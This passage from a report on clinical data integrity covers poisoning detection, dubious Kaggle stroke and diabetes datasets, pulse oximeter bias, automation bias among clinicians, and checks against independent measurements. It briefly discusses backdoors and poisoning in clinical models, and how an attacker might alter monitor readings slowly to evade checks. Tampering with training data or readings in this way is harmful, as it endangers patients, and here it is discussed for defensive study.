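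Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoning by running several models side by side, including older versions and models from other vendors, and investigating if they suddenly begin to disagree about one group of patients. Nobody has tested this in a hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that a real change in medical practice could cause the same disagreement. They add that hospitals often avoid searching for patterns across identifiable patients' records for fear of breaking privacy rules, although American and European law permits some such searches for security. They read FDA guidance as dealing mainly with falling performance and not addressing resistance to poisoning.

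### Two public datasets of unknown origin

Many published models are built on doubtful data, even where no attacker is known to have altered it. Kaggle, a website owned by Google, hosts more than 550,000 datasets, most of them uploaded by users. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of its large patient datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They checked both against nine items about the source of the data from TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, and neither dataset met any of the nine. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic.

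They also found 125 published studies that had used these two datasets to build prediction models. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, the studies came from 32 countries, and 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. Developers had built another 11 into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online.

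The evidence of clinical use seems to come from what the papers' authors wrote. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes three articles. The first was about a model that a hospital in Indonesia was going to use. In the second, the authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic, and in the third, they claimed their model had diagnosed a stroke. These accounts do not show how many patients the models affected. The models are also a different kind of product from the sepsis and deterioration scores in most hospitals' record systems, which usually come from the EHR vendor.

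Both datasets had warning signs. They contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, whereas more than half the values were missing in the intensive care data that Joe and colleagues used. Published accounts of the stroke data's origin also conflicted, with different papers naming clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers, and records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

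A model trained on such data can still seem to work. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, a 2026 paper on statistical methods, used the stroke dataset as an example and called it a retrospective cohort, a term for a group of real patients whose past records researchers study. The paper's model had an AUROC of 0.847. That may show only that stroke is linked to age and blood glucose in the table, and anyone inventing the data would have included that link.

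The missing information also makes the score hard to interpret, because a risk means little without a time period. In this dataset, 4.87% of people had a stroke, but nobody has documented when the strokes happened or how long the people were followed. If a model trained on it estimates a patient's stroke risk at 5%, that could mean 5% this year, 5% over a lifetime, or a 5% chance that the patient has already had a stroke.

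### Which dataset Kaggle removed

Kaggle has removed a third dataset, which is easy to confuse with the two that Gibson and colleagues examined. It contained photographs that supposedly showed the faces of people who had had a stroke. Many of them had Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial weakness, and others were celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained that it contained images from one of the journal's papers.

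| Dataset | Where it stood in mid-2026 | Retractions |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke table | Online | Seven papers that used the stroke or diabetes table |
| Diabetes table | Kaggle said it broke no rules; Gibson and colleagues asked for its removal | Included in the same seven |
| Photographs of faces | Removed for copyright infringement | One in *Scientific Reports*, on 29 June |

The count of seven comes from the Queensland University of Technology, where Gibson works (QUT, 2026), and leaves more than 110 of the 125 papers standing. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe their own data, that synthetic data are legitimate there, and that such datasets are not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions. This position is reasonable for a website where people practise data analysis, but it doesn't help a doctor who finds a stroke calculator online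 and has no way of knowing what data it was built on.

Removing the stroke table from Kaggle would not end its use. Another data portal has listed it since October 2024 as *Stroke Prediction Dataset* (2024), credited to fedesoriano, the Kaggle user who posted it. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction* used the table in a proposed system for monitoring patients. Uddin's *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* (2025) contains 50,000 artificial records modelled on the table and generated by the AI model GPT-4o. Uddin clearly labels them as synthetic, but a later user may not repeat the label.

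Review articles make the data's origin harder to see. Gibson and colleagues found that 86 of them cited models built on the two tables. Barnett told Retraction Watch that this has a laundering effect, because few readers of a review go back to the original data. When the researchers challenged one paper, its corresponding author defended the dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used it. The journal later retracted the paper. A July 2026 preprint justified using the stroke table on the grounds that more than 100 studies had already done so, a figure it took from the research that had exposed the table.

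Nobody knows how common the problem is. Gibson and colleagues picked two datasets that looked suspicious and now plan to audit 100 more. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) found similar problems with medical images on Kaggle and another sharing site, Hugging Face, including duplicates, vague licences and missing descriptions.

### What provenance checks can catch

The simplest check for both Kaggle tables was to ask who had collected the data, from which patients, when, where and how. A developer would have found no answer and could have rejected the tables for that reason alone. Counting duplicates and missing values takes a few more minutes. Barnett used a reverse image search to trace some of the photographs to the journal that owned them.

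Authors can also say that they do not know where their data came from. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a 2026 paper, states that its 1,000 records could be real, partly synthetic or wholly invented, and uses them only to compare methods. Such openness may be unusual. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, another 2026 study, found that papers on COVID-19 models followed the reporting checklists poorly, and that those using machine learning did worse than those using conventional statistics. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* can tell authors what to report, but a journal has to insist on it, and someone has to verify the answers, because a paper that named a clinic in Bangladesh as the source of the stroke data would have appeared to comply.

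Each check suits some problems better than others:

| Check | Invented patients | Lasting device bias | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who collected the data, where, when and how, and confirm it | Likely to catch it | Might, if the answer names the device | Unlikely to catch it |
| Count duplicates and missing values | Often catches it | Would miss it | Unlikely to catch it |
| Compare a sample with the original hospital records | Catches it, as there are none | Would miss it, as the originals are also wrong | Catches it if someone altered only the copy |

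A careful forger can get past the second check by leaving some values missing, as Uddin did in the synthetic stroke records so that users could practise dealing with missing data.

The third check works only if the sample is large enough. If 5% of the records in a dataset are altered, comparing 60 randomly chosen records with the originals gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. If only 0.2% are altered, the chance falls to 11%, and the checker would need to compare about 1,500 records to raise it to 95%.

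Data from a well-documented source can also be measured inaccurately. Young, McDonald and Shields (2021) found in *Glycated haemoglobin measurements from UK Biobank* that results for a common diabetes blood test in UK Biobank, a well-documented research collection of data from British volunteers, differed from those in the same people's ordinary medical records. A researcher who combined the two sets of results could have introduced a bias, even though the origin of both was known.

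If a model performs well on a hospital's own patients, it mostly doesn't matter whether its training data were invented. A proper local test of ranking and calibration would expose most models built on invented data, and it is better evidence than a completed checklist. But the test needs outcomes that don't depend on the same faulty devices, and it would miss a backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear. For detecting a possible backdoor, knowing who had been able to change the training records would be more useful than measuring AUROC again.

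## Why clinical staff may not notice

The nurse or doctor at the bedside is the last person who can catch a wrong score before it affects treatment. In the earlier example, the monitor showed 96% instead of 93%, which lowered the patient's NEWS2 total from 5 to 3. A careful nurse might add up the points again, but would still get 3, because the recalculation starts from the same wrong reading and can only catch errors in the software's arithmetic.

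The patient's appearance may not help staff much, because patients vary. A total of 3 also looks normal, since about four in five sets of measurements in a large hospital score below 5, by the estimate given earlier.

Staff are also less likely to notice a missed alert than a false one, because only a false alert brings someone to the bedside. If the patient is much worse six hours later, staff will probably blame the infection, since sepsis can develop that fast even when every reading is accurate.

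### The pulse oximeter precedent

Pulse oximeters already produce silent errors of this kind in hospitals, without any attacker. They tend to read too high in people with darker skin, so a reading can look normal when the oxygen level in the arterial blood is dangerously low. Only a test on blood from an artery reveals this condition, called occult hypoxaemia.

In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) measured how often occult hypoxaemia occurred on the general wards of the US Veterans Health Administration, which has more than 100 hospitals. They defined it as an arterial blood oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% or more. In records from 2013 to 2019, they found 30,039 oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood test. Among readings of 92% or more, occult hypoxaemia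 occurred in 15.6% of those from white patients and 19.6% of those from Black patients. The median blood result was about 94% in both groups, but the median oximeter reading was 95% in white patients and 97% in Black patients, a difference of one point on the NEWS2 chart.

Those rates probably don't apply to every patient on a ward. Doctors tend to order the blood test when they are worried, and these hospitals did fewer than two for every 1,000 days on which a patient had an oximeter reading. The study estimated that the difference between the groups added 573,000 instances of occult hypoxaemia in Black patients over the seven years, but this assumes that unchecked readings were wrong as often as checked ones.

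Staff on these wards usually typed the oximeter reading into the record themselves. They entered false readings even though they saw the number and the patient together.

*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened to such patients afterwards. The study matched the first arterial blood test from each of 87,971 hospital stays in five American databases, mostly in intensive care, with an oximeter reading from the previous five minutes. It defined a hidden lack of oxygen as an oximeter reading of 88% or more with a blood result below 88%, so its rates can't be compared with those from the Veterans hospitals. About 7% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 5% of white and Asian patients met this definition.

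Patients with a hidden lack of oxygen died in hospital more often than other patients. Among Black patients, about 21% of those with a hidden lack of oxygen died, compared with 15% of the others. Among white patients, the figures were 26% and 15%. The link with death remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ failure at the time of the test. A day after the test, patients with a hidden lack of oxygen also had more organ failure, with an average score of 7.2 on a standard scale compared with 6.3 for the others, although only about half of the stays had this score.

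The study doesn't prove that the false readings caused the deaths. The patients with hidden low oxygen had worse blood results before the test, and poor circulation in very sick patients can make an oximeter less accurate. But the study also found that the patients most exposed to the error were less likely to get the test that would reveal it. Doctors ordered an arterial blood test in 5.6% of stays for white patients, 2.8% for Black patients and 1.9% for Hispanic patients.

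Race is only a rough guide to skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly with an instrument that records reflected light. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the NHS in England had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. The 903 patients were on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, where staff were already taking arterial blood samples.

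At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. The effect on missed cases was much larger. The NHS had told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, an estimated 62% of the worst of the five oximeters' readings from patients with dark skin were above 94%, compared with 27% from patients with light skin. A small bias in a risk score can likewise cause many missed cases among patients near an alert threshold.

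The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy did not reveal the problem because it combines bias with random error. The random error was so large that a difference of about a point in the bias hardly changed the total. Martin and colleagues did not test the oximeters that hospitals normally use, so their percentages may not apply on a ward.

The bias can also affect scores calculated from the readings. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Scoring based on oxygen levels picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in white participants, which could make Black participants' illness look milder than it was.

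### How long the bias was known

Researchers had reported the skin-colour bias of pulse oximeters in critically ill patients by 1990, according to Valbuena and colleagues. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that in 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers check their oximeters on people with a range of skin colours. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries of devices cleared since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

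The FDA first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive, 31 years after the 1990 report. Its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes stricter testing but does not bind manufacturers. Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin, which is the largest average difference they found among the five oximeters they studied.

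An oximeter's bias is in some ways harder to notice at the bedside than tampering. A second oximeter may well have the same bias and seem to confirm the first, whereas comparing a tampered monitor with an untouched one would reveal the tampering. But researchers could find the oximeter bias later in old records because it affected thousands of patients in the same direction, while a false reading given once to one patient would leave no such pattern.

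### When clinicians see a wrong prediction

Clinicians can also accept a wrong prediction when the patient information in front of them is correct. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

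*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to also see an explanation, a coloured map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

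| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations made little difference to the harm. The gap between the last two rows was not statistically significant, even though some of the maps clearly highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Real staff might do better because they can examine the patient and ask a colleague, which the participants could not do with a written case. But the case histories were accurate and gave the participants good grounds to disagree with the model, while a nurse whose monitor is wrong has weaker grounds for doing so.

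Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
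|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

People may follow advice they don't much trust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, which may explain the difference.

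In all these experiments, people could see the advice and question it, but when a sepsis alert fails to appear, staff have nothing to question. Staff who have seen many false alerts may well be sceptical of the next one, but that doesn't help a patient who needed an alert and didn't get one.

### Simulated attacks on devices

In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) tested what nurses do when monitors show false readings. Twenty intensive care nurses each worked a simulated night shift in a German training ward, looking after three patients played by actors. A colleague who secretly knew about the experiment helped them. The researchers made the monitors falsely show dangerously low blood pressure, first for one patient, then for a second and a third, and finally for all six on the ward. The actors who could speak normally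 said they felt fine.

For about four minutes, only the monitors of the nurses' own patients raised alarms, and none of the nurses rejected the readings. Once all six monitors were raising alarms, 12 of the 20 nurses concluded that the monitors were wrong. The other eight did not, even though the colleague had told each of them that something might be wrong with the monitoring system. Four of the eight stopped treating the patients because they were confused or frustrated, and the other four kept giving treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

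This test was easier than a silent error would be. Loud alarms drew the nurses' attention, the patients contradicted the monitors, and six people seemed to collapse at once. If someone had made a single patient's blood pressure look normal, no alarm would have sounded and the nurse would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The nurses were under pressure, though, and some might have worked out what was happening if they had had more than a few minutes.

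*Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (Dameff, Selzer and colleagues, 2019) describes three exercises in Arizona in which emergency doctors treated simulated patients harmed by their medical devices. One patient's drug pump had delivered an overdose, another's insulin pump had done the same, and the third's implanted defibrillator kept giving unnecessary shocks. All three doctors found the right treatment, but none suspected that someone had tampered with the device. "Assessment of the technology we use is not even on my radar," one of them said afterwards. The doctor with the faulty drug pump would have fetched the same kind of pump for the next patient.

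Three doctors are too few to show how often this would happen, and these devices harmed patients directly instead of misreporting their condition. Straw, Dobbin and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies*, found a similar problem with accidental faults. In their simulations with 14 doctors, nurses and medical students at three British hospitals, participants rarely suspected technology as the cause, and this was one of the main obstacles to good care. Participants were also less confident about software faults than about broken hardware, which they could often see on a scan. One recalled a real case in which staff took an hour to work out that a ventilator had broken.

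### What incident reports leave out

The earlier figure, that more than 80% of reported events with AI devices involved problems in acquiring data, comes from a study of 266 reports to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Most of these events were breakdowns, so the figure doesn't show that AI devices often receive false readings. In 203 of the 218 reports of data problems, the device had captured no data, for example because a part had broken or a scan had stopped halfway. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

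Only 15 reports, about 6% of the total, described data that were wrong or contaminated. Three of these were about oxygen readings from patient monitors, and two of the three described readings that seemed too high.

A breakdown interrupts a scan, so somebody has to deal with it, but a silent error gets into the database only if somebody notices that a reading was wrong and suspects the device. The doctors in Arizona did not do this even when their patients nearly died. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and hospitals and other health care facilities filed 11. A manufacturer can examine a broken part, but it cannot know that a patient's saturation was 93% when the monitor showed 96%.

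The researchers also left out ordinary devices that supply data to a separate AI program. If a pulse oximeter had misled a hospital's sepsis model, a report about that oximeter would not have been among the 266.

Even the reports that people do file often lack useful detail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a 2025 study of reports about AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing about the models' training or test data. An investigator could therefore learn from them that a fault had happened, but not how common it was, and a lack of reports about false readings is poor evidence that they are rare.

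### Errors that staff do catch

Clinicians do stop some errors before they cause harm. In 11 of the 266 reports, someone caught the problem in time, and these cases included excessive calculated doses of insulin and radiation.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, give better evidence. They asked 38 intensive care doctors to examine simulated patients with sepsis and prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors then saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it and made a third of it dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. In some of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the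 nurse tried to change their minds and succeeded only 5% of the time.

Doctors can also improve on advice that is poor but not dangerous. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases that their AI system was known to handle badly. Physicians who saw the system's plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following them.

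These results weigh against those of Jabbour and colleagues, because they show that clinicians don't simply follow the advice they are given. They are less reassuring about false readings. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study had accurate information about the patient and chose a dose before seeing the advice, so they could compare the two. The dangerous doses were also extreme, whereas a NEWS2 total of 3 when the correct total is 5 is not an extreme error. And the doctors looked at the patient's monitor and chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they might not have found a fault there.

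To notice a fault, staff need information that doesn't come from the faulty device. In the final phase of the German simulation, the nurses who rejected the monitors talked more to their patients and their colleague than the others did. Five nurses measured a patient's blood pressure with a cuff and stethoscope and got a normal result. Four stopped trusting the monitors. The fifth saw that the two results disagreed and checked the cables, but couldn't explain the difference and gave up.

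## Checking devices and readings against independent measurements

A hospital can routinely compare readings with independent measurements before they enter the risk model, without waiting for a nurse to become suspicious. Some nurses in the German simulation made this comparison with a cuff and stethoscope. It is most informative when the two measurements share no sensor, software or network.

### Limits on values and on their rate of change

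The range checks described earlier catch impossible values, such as a temperature typed in Fahrenheit, but not plausible errors. Narrower limits would catch more, but they would also reject real readings from very ill patients. In *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025) cleaned intensive care records for research by keeping only heart rates of 30 to 140, mean blood pressures of 50 to 180 mmHg and oximeter readings of at least 80%. A live filter with those limits would reject a true pulse of 150, which scores 3 points on NEWS2.

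A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before. It would flag a pulse that jumped from 80 to 180 within seconds, as in the McAfee demonstration. Accurate readings can jump too, such as when a patient starts oxygen or the heart changes rhythm, so it is safer for the software to prompt staff to repeat the measurement than to delete the value. The check misses a monitor that has always read 3 points high, and an attacker could avoid it by changing the reading slowly.

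Too little change in a reading can also be a warning. A real pulse varies from minute to minute, so a reading of exactly 80 for an hour is probably not live. The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters recommends that the device indicate when its signal is inadequate and when a reading is not current because updates are more than 30 seconds apart. A risk model can use those indicators only if the monitor sends them with the reading.

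### Pulse from the heart tracing and from the oximeter

Many monitored patients have two sensors that measure heart rate. Electrodes on the chest detect the electrical signal of each heartbeat, and an oximeter detects the blood arriving at the finger. The two rates should normally be within a few beats per minute of each other. A large gap may mean that a clip is loose, that a sensor is on the wrong patient, or that someone has falsified one of the signals. Some irregular heart rhythms also cause a gap, because weak beats may not reach the finger.

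Agreement between the two pulse rates is little evidence that the oxygen reading is correct. Software that added 3 points to the saturation and left the pulse rate unchanged would pass this check every time. Two matching false signals would also pass, as in the replay attacks described earlier. The same bedside monitor often calculates both rates, so anyone who controls its software may be able to change them together.

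### Oximeter readings and arterial blood

The best comparison for an oximeter is a blood gas test, in which an analyser measures the oxygen saturation of blood from an artery, but a single comparison proves little. Sato and colleagues collected 19,804 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from 4,781 intensive care admissions. In 26% of the pairs, the oximeter read at least 3 percentage points higher than the blood test.

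A hospital therefore needs to know how much pulse oximetry and arterial measurements of oxygen saturation normally differ. The table lists results from four studies, in this order: *Norepinephrine Dose and Pulse Oximetry Agreement During Critical Illness* (Yilmaz, Erdemir and colleagues, 2026), *Agreement between pulse oximetry and arterial oxygen saturation measurement*, *Impact of COVID-19 on the association between pulse oximetry and arterial oxygenation* and *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in emergency department patients with severe sepsis*. The last study's standard deviation was calculated from its published limits.

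| Patients | Pairs | Average difference, oximeter minus blood | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, on a drug that raises blood pressure | 1,050 | 0.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Critical care during the covid-19 pandemic | 1,539 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Severe lung failure | 110 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Emergency department, severe sepsis | 88 | 2.75 | 3.1 |

A standard deviation of 3 points is a reasonable working figure. The number of independent pairs needed to detect an added bias is then

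n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the bias to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the hospital is looking for errors in either direction (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias (the test's power). For a bias of 3 points, n = 7.84 × 9 / 9, or about 8 pairs. For a bias of 1 point, n = 7.84 × 9 / 1, or about 71.

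Suppose a hospital suspects one monitor and compares it with blood tests from eight patients. The monitor reads 4 points higher on average, which is 3 points more than the usual difference of 1. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error, which measures how much their average varies by chance, is 3/√8, or 1.06 points. The excess is 2.8 times the standard error, well beyond the cut-off of 1.96, so the hospital has good reason to take the monitor out of use. With only two patients, the same excess would be 1.4 times the standard error, which is too little to show whether the monitor is faulty.

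The formula assumes that the hospital already knows σ. If the hospital has to estimate σ from the same few pairs, it needs about 10 pairs instead of 8. The number also depends on the patient group. In the study of severe lung failure, the standard deviation was 4.1 points in patients with covid-19 and 2.5 in the others, so detecting a 3-point bias would take about 15 pairs in the first group and 6 in the second.

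The usual difference also varies between groups of patients. It was 2.75 points in the emergency patients with sepsis, so a sound monitor used mainly for such patients could appear to have an added bias of 1.75 points. Using more pairs would make this mistake more likely, because the test would be more likely to detect the difference between the patients. The fair comparison is with other monitors used on similar patients. A hospital that tested 200 sound monitors at the 5% significance level should also expect about 10 false alarms, so it should repeat the test before blaming a device.

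### Repeated pairs and mislabelled samples

Eight pairs from one patient are worth much less than one pair from each of eight patients. A patient with cold fingers may have a high oximeter reading every time, so the later pairs mostly repeat what the first one showed. If a hospital has n pairs in all, with m from each patient, the equivalent number of independent pairs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

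where ρ is the correlation between differences in the same patient. With an invented ρ of 0.5, four pairs from each of two patients are worth 3.2 independent pairs, and eight from one patient are worth 1.8. However many pairs the hospital took from that one patient, they would never be worth more than two.

Yilmaz and colleagues had 1,050 measurement pairs from only 196 patients. After adjusting for repeated measurements in the same patients, they found no consistent link between drug dose and how much oximeter errors varied. Errors had seemed to vary more at some doses than at others in the unadjusted data, but most of that pattern came from the repeated measurements.

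Collecting the pairs is a bigger obstacle on an ordinary ward. Doctors on the American veterans' wards described earlier ordered fewer than two arterial tests for every 1,000 patient-days with an oximeter reading. At that rate, one monitor in daily use would take about 11 years to collect eight pairs. The hospital would have to arrange the comparison deliberately or use a trusted second oximeter, though the two might share a skin-tone bias. Intensive care units test blood far more often, but much of the data comes from the same few patients. The two measurements must also be taken close together. Sato and colleagues dropped 44,330 of the 70,304 records with both measurements because the two were more than ten minutes apart.

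The blood result can itself be misleading, because staff sometimes label venous blood, which contains much less oxygen, as arterial. The emergency department study found two venous samples among its 90 supposedly arterial ones. In *Beyond labels*, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2025) found that oximeters typically read 27 percentage points above the saturation of venous samples, but only 0.4 points above that of arterial samples. One venous sample among eight pairs would therefore raise the average difference by more than 3 points, enough to make an accurate monitor appear faulty.

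### Programs that look for honest errors

Helleberg and colleagues built a program to find such samples. They used all 33,800 blood gas samples taken in 2018 from 691 admissions to a Swedish intensive care unit. A specialist reviewed every sample, and a second checked the doubtful cases. They found 150 wrong labels (0.44%) across 80 admissions.

The best program was a set of decision trees using nine inputs, the most useful of which was the difference between the oximeter reading and the blood saturation. On 6,814 samples from patients whose data were not used to train it, it correctly classified 95.9% of the non-arterial samples and 99.9% of the arterial ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare categories, was 0.9974 out of a possible 1.0. These are excellent results, but most samples were easy to classify and already had the right label. The program misclassified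 about 34 samples, while only about 30 would have been mislabelled originally at a rate of 0.44%, so a person would still need to review the samples it flagged.

Sato and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting, without a blood test, when an oximeter reads at least 3 points too high. Their program used the patient's age, sex, race, weight for height, vital signs and treatment.

| Test data | AUROC |
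|---|---|
| Held-back records from the database used for training | 0.73 |
| Records from a Boston hospital | 0.56 |
| Later records from the same hospital, after adjustment on its earlier ones | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.56 is close to chance, so another hospital could not rely on the program without adjusting it first. The Boston data included 9,339 pairs, and the final test used 3,386 of them. Low blood pressure and low temperature were among the signs of a misleading reading, which makes sense because both reduce blood flow to the finger.

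Both programs look for unintentional errors, and neither research team tested its program on tampering. Sato and colleagues' program predicts whether the patient's condition makes an oximeter unreliable. If someone altered the monitor of a warm patient with good blood pressure, nothing in the patient's condition would lead the program to predict an error, and some of its inputs might come from the altered monitor.

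Helleberg and colleagues' program could hide an attack. If a monitor showed 97% when the arterial saturation was 70%, the large gap would make the arterial sample look venous. Staff who accepted the program's correction would discard the evidence that the monitor was wrong. This is an inference from how the program works, and its other inputs might prevent the mistake, but a hospital that suspects tampering should confirm the sample's source with the person who took it.

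### Testing a monitor on the bench

Technicians can connect a monitor to a patient simulator, a device that imitates a patient's signals. For blood pressure or the heart tracing, the simulator can produce much the same signal as a body. Oxygen saturation is harder to imitate because each manufacturer's oximeters use their own curve, stored in software, to convert light measurements into a saturation, according to McMahon's *There's no such thing as a SpO2 simulator*, written for a company that sells oximeter testers. Manufacturers make these curves by having volunteers breathe less and less oxygen while a laboratory measures the oxygen saturation of their arterial blood.

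The technician has to select which manufacturer's curve the tester reproduces, so the tester cannot show whether that curve is right. In its draft, the FDA calls such testers unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of saturation readings, though they can check pulse rate, alarms and how the device handles a weak signal.

A bench test could still be a quick way to find altered software, and it needs no blood sample. If the tester is set to 93% and one monitor shows 96% while another of the same model shows 93%, something is wrong with the first monitor or its sensor. An electronic tester sends its signal down the cable and bypasses the sensor, so it can miss a sensor fault, whereas an optical tester uses an artificial finger to test the sensor, cable and monitor together. McMahon also advises testing abnormal values, because most monitors are accurate in the normal range.

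The bench test would miss software that added the error only at certain times or for certain patients. It would also miss a change made on the network, unless the technician traced the simulated 93% through to a test record in the EHR.

Monitors need testing on the ward even when the manufacturer supplies accuracy figures. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults. Twenty-eight met the 2017 international limit of 4 points, and 22 met the FDA's 2013 limit of 3 points. Both limits apply to √(bias² + SD²), which combines bias and random error, so an oximeter with a bias of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2 would have an error of 3.6 points and meet the 4-point limit. The 2026 edition of the international standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, lowers the limit, but the clinical tests use a sample of devices and can't reveal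 what happens to a particular monitor later.

### Control samples and running averages

Laboratories have a stronger routine check, because they can run a sample whose correct result they already know. Gürsoy Doruk, Uysal and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and management of differences in biochemical results across identical analyzers*, describe the practice at a 1,500-bed Turkish university hospital. Twice a day, each analyser measures control samples at two concentrations. Staff run patients' samples only if the results pass three rules, based on how much the controls normally vary:

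- No result is more than 3 standard deviations from its expected value.
- No two consecutive results are more than 2 standard deviations away in the same direction.
- No group has one result more than 2 standard deviations too high and another more than 2 too low.

If a fault shifts both controls by 3 standard deviations, there is about an 87% chance that any given pair of results will break a rule. For a shift of 1 standard deviation, the chance is only about 6%, so a small bias could go undetected for a week or more.

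Two analysers can pass these rules and still disagree. Gürsoy Doruk and colleagues compared identical machines on 20 tests over a year, using control results that had already passed. For creatinine, sodium and total protein, the combined bias and random error exceeded a strict European target in all 12 months, although most tests met a looser German standard. The laboratory also measures samples from an outside organisation. This is usually the most reliable way to find bias, but the results can take up to two weeks.

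A running average of patients' results can reveal a shift between control runs. Suppose sodium results normally have a standard deviation of 4 units. The average of 50 patients then has a standard error of about 0.6, so an analyser that starts reading 2 units too high will soon stand out. A run of unusual patients can also shift the average. Changing one patient's result by 10 units moves the average by only 0.2, which is too little to notice.

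Control samples also cannot show what happened to the blood before it reached the analyser. Fluid from a drip can contaminate a sample and change several results at once. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) tested a program that looks for the resulting patterns. At the hospital where researchers developed it, the program detected 85.8% of contaminated samples and correctly passed 99.3% of the others. In an outside dataset, it detected all the contaminated samples and correctly passed 98.0% of the others. Contamination was rare, so the outside figures imply that only about 15% of the program's warnings there were correct. This program, too, relies on a recognisable pattern left by an accident, and an attacker could choose values that lack it.

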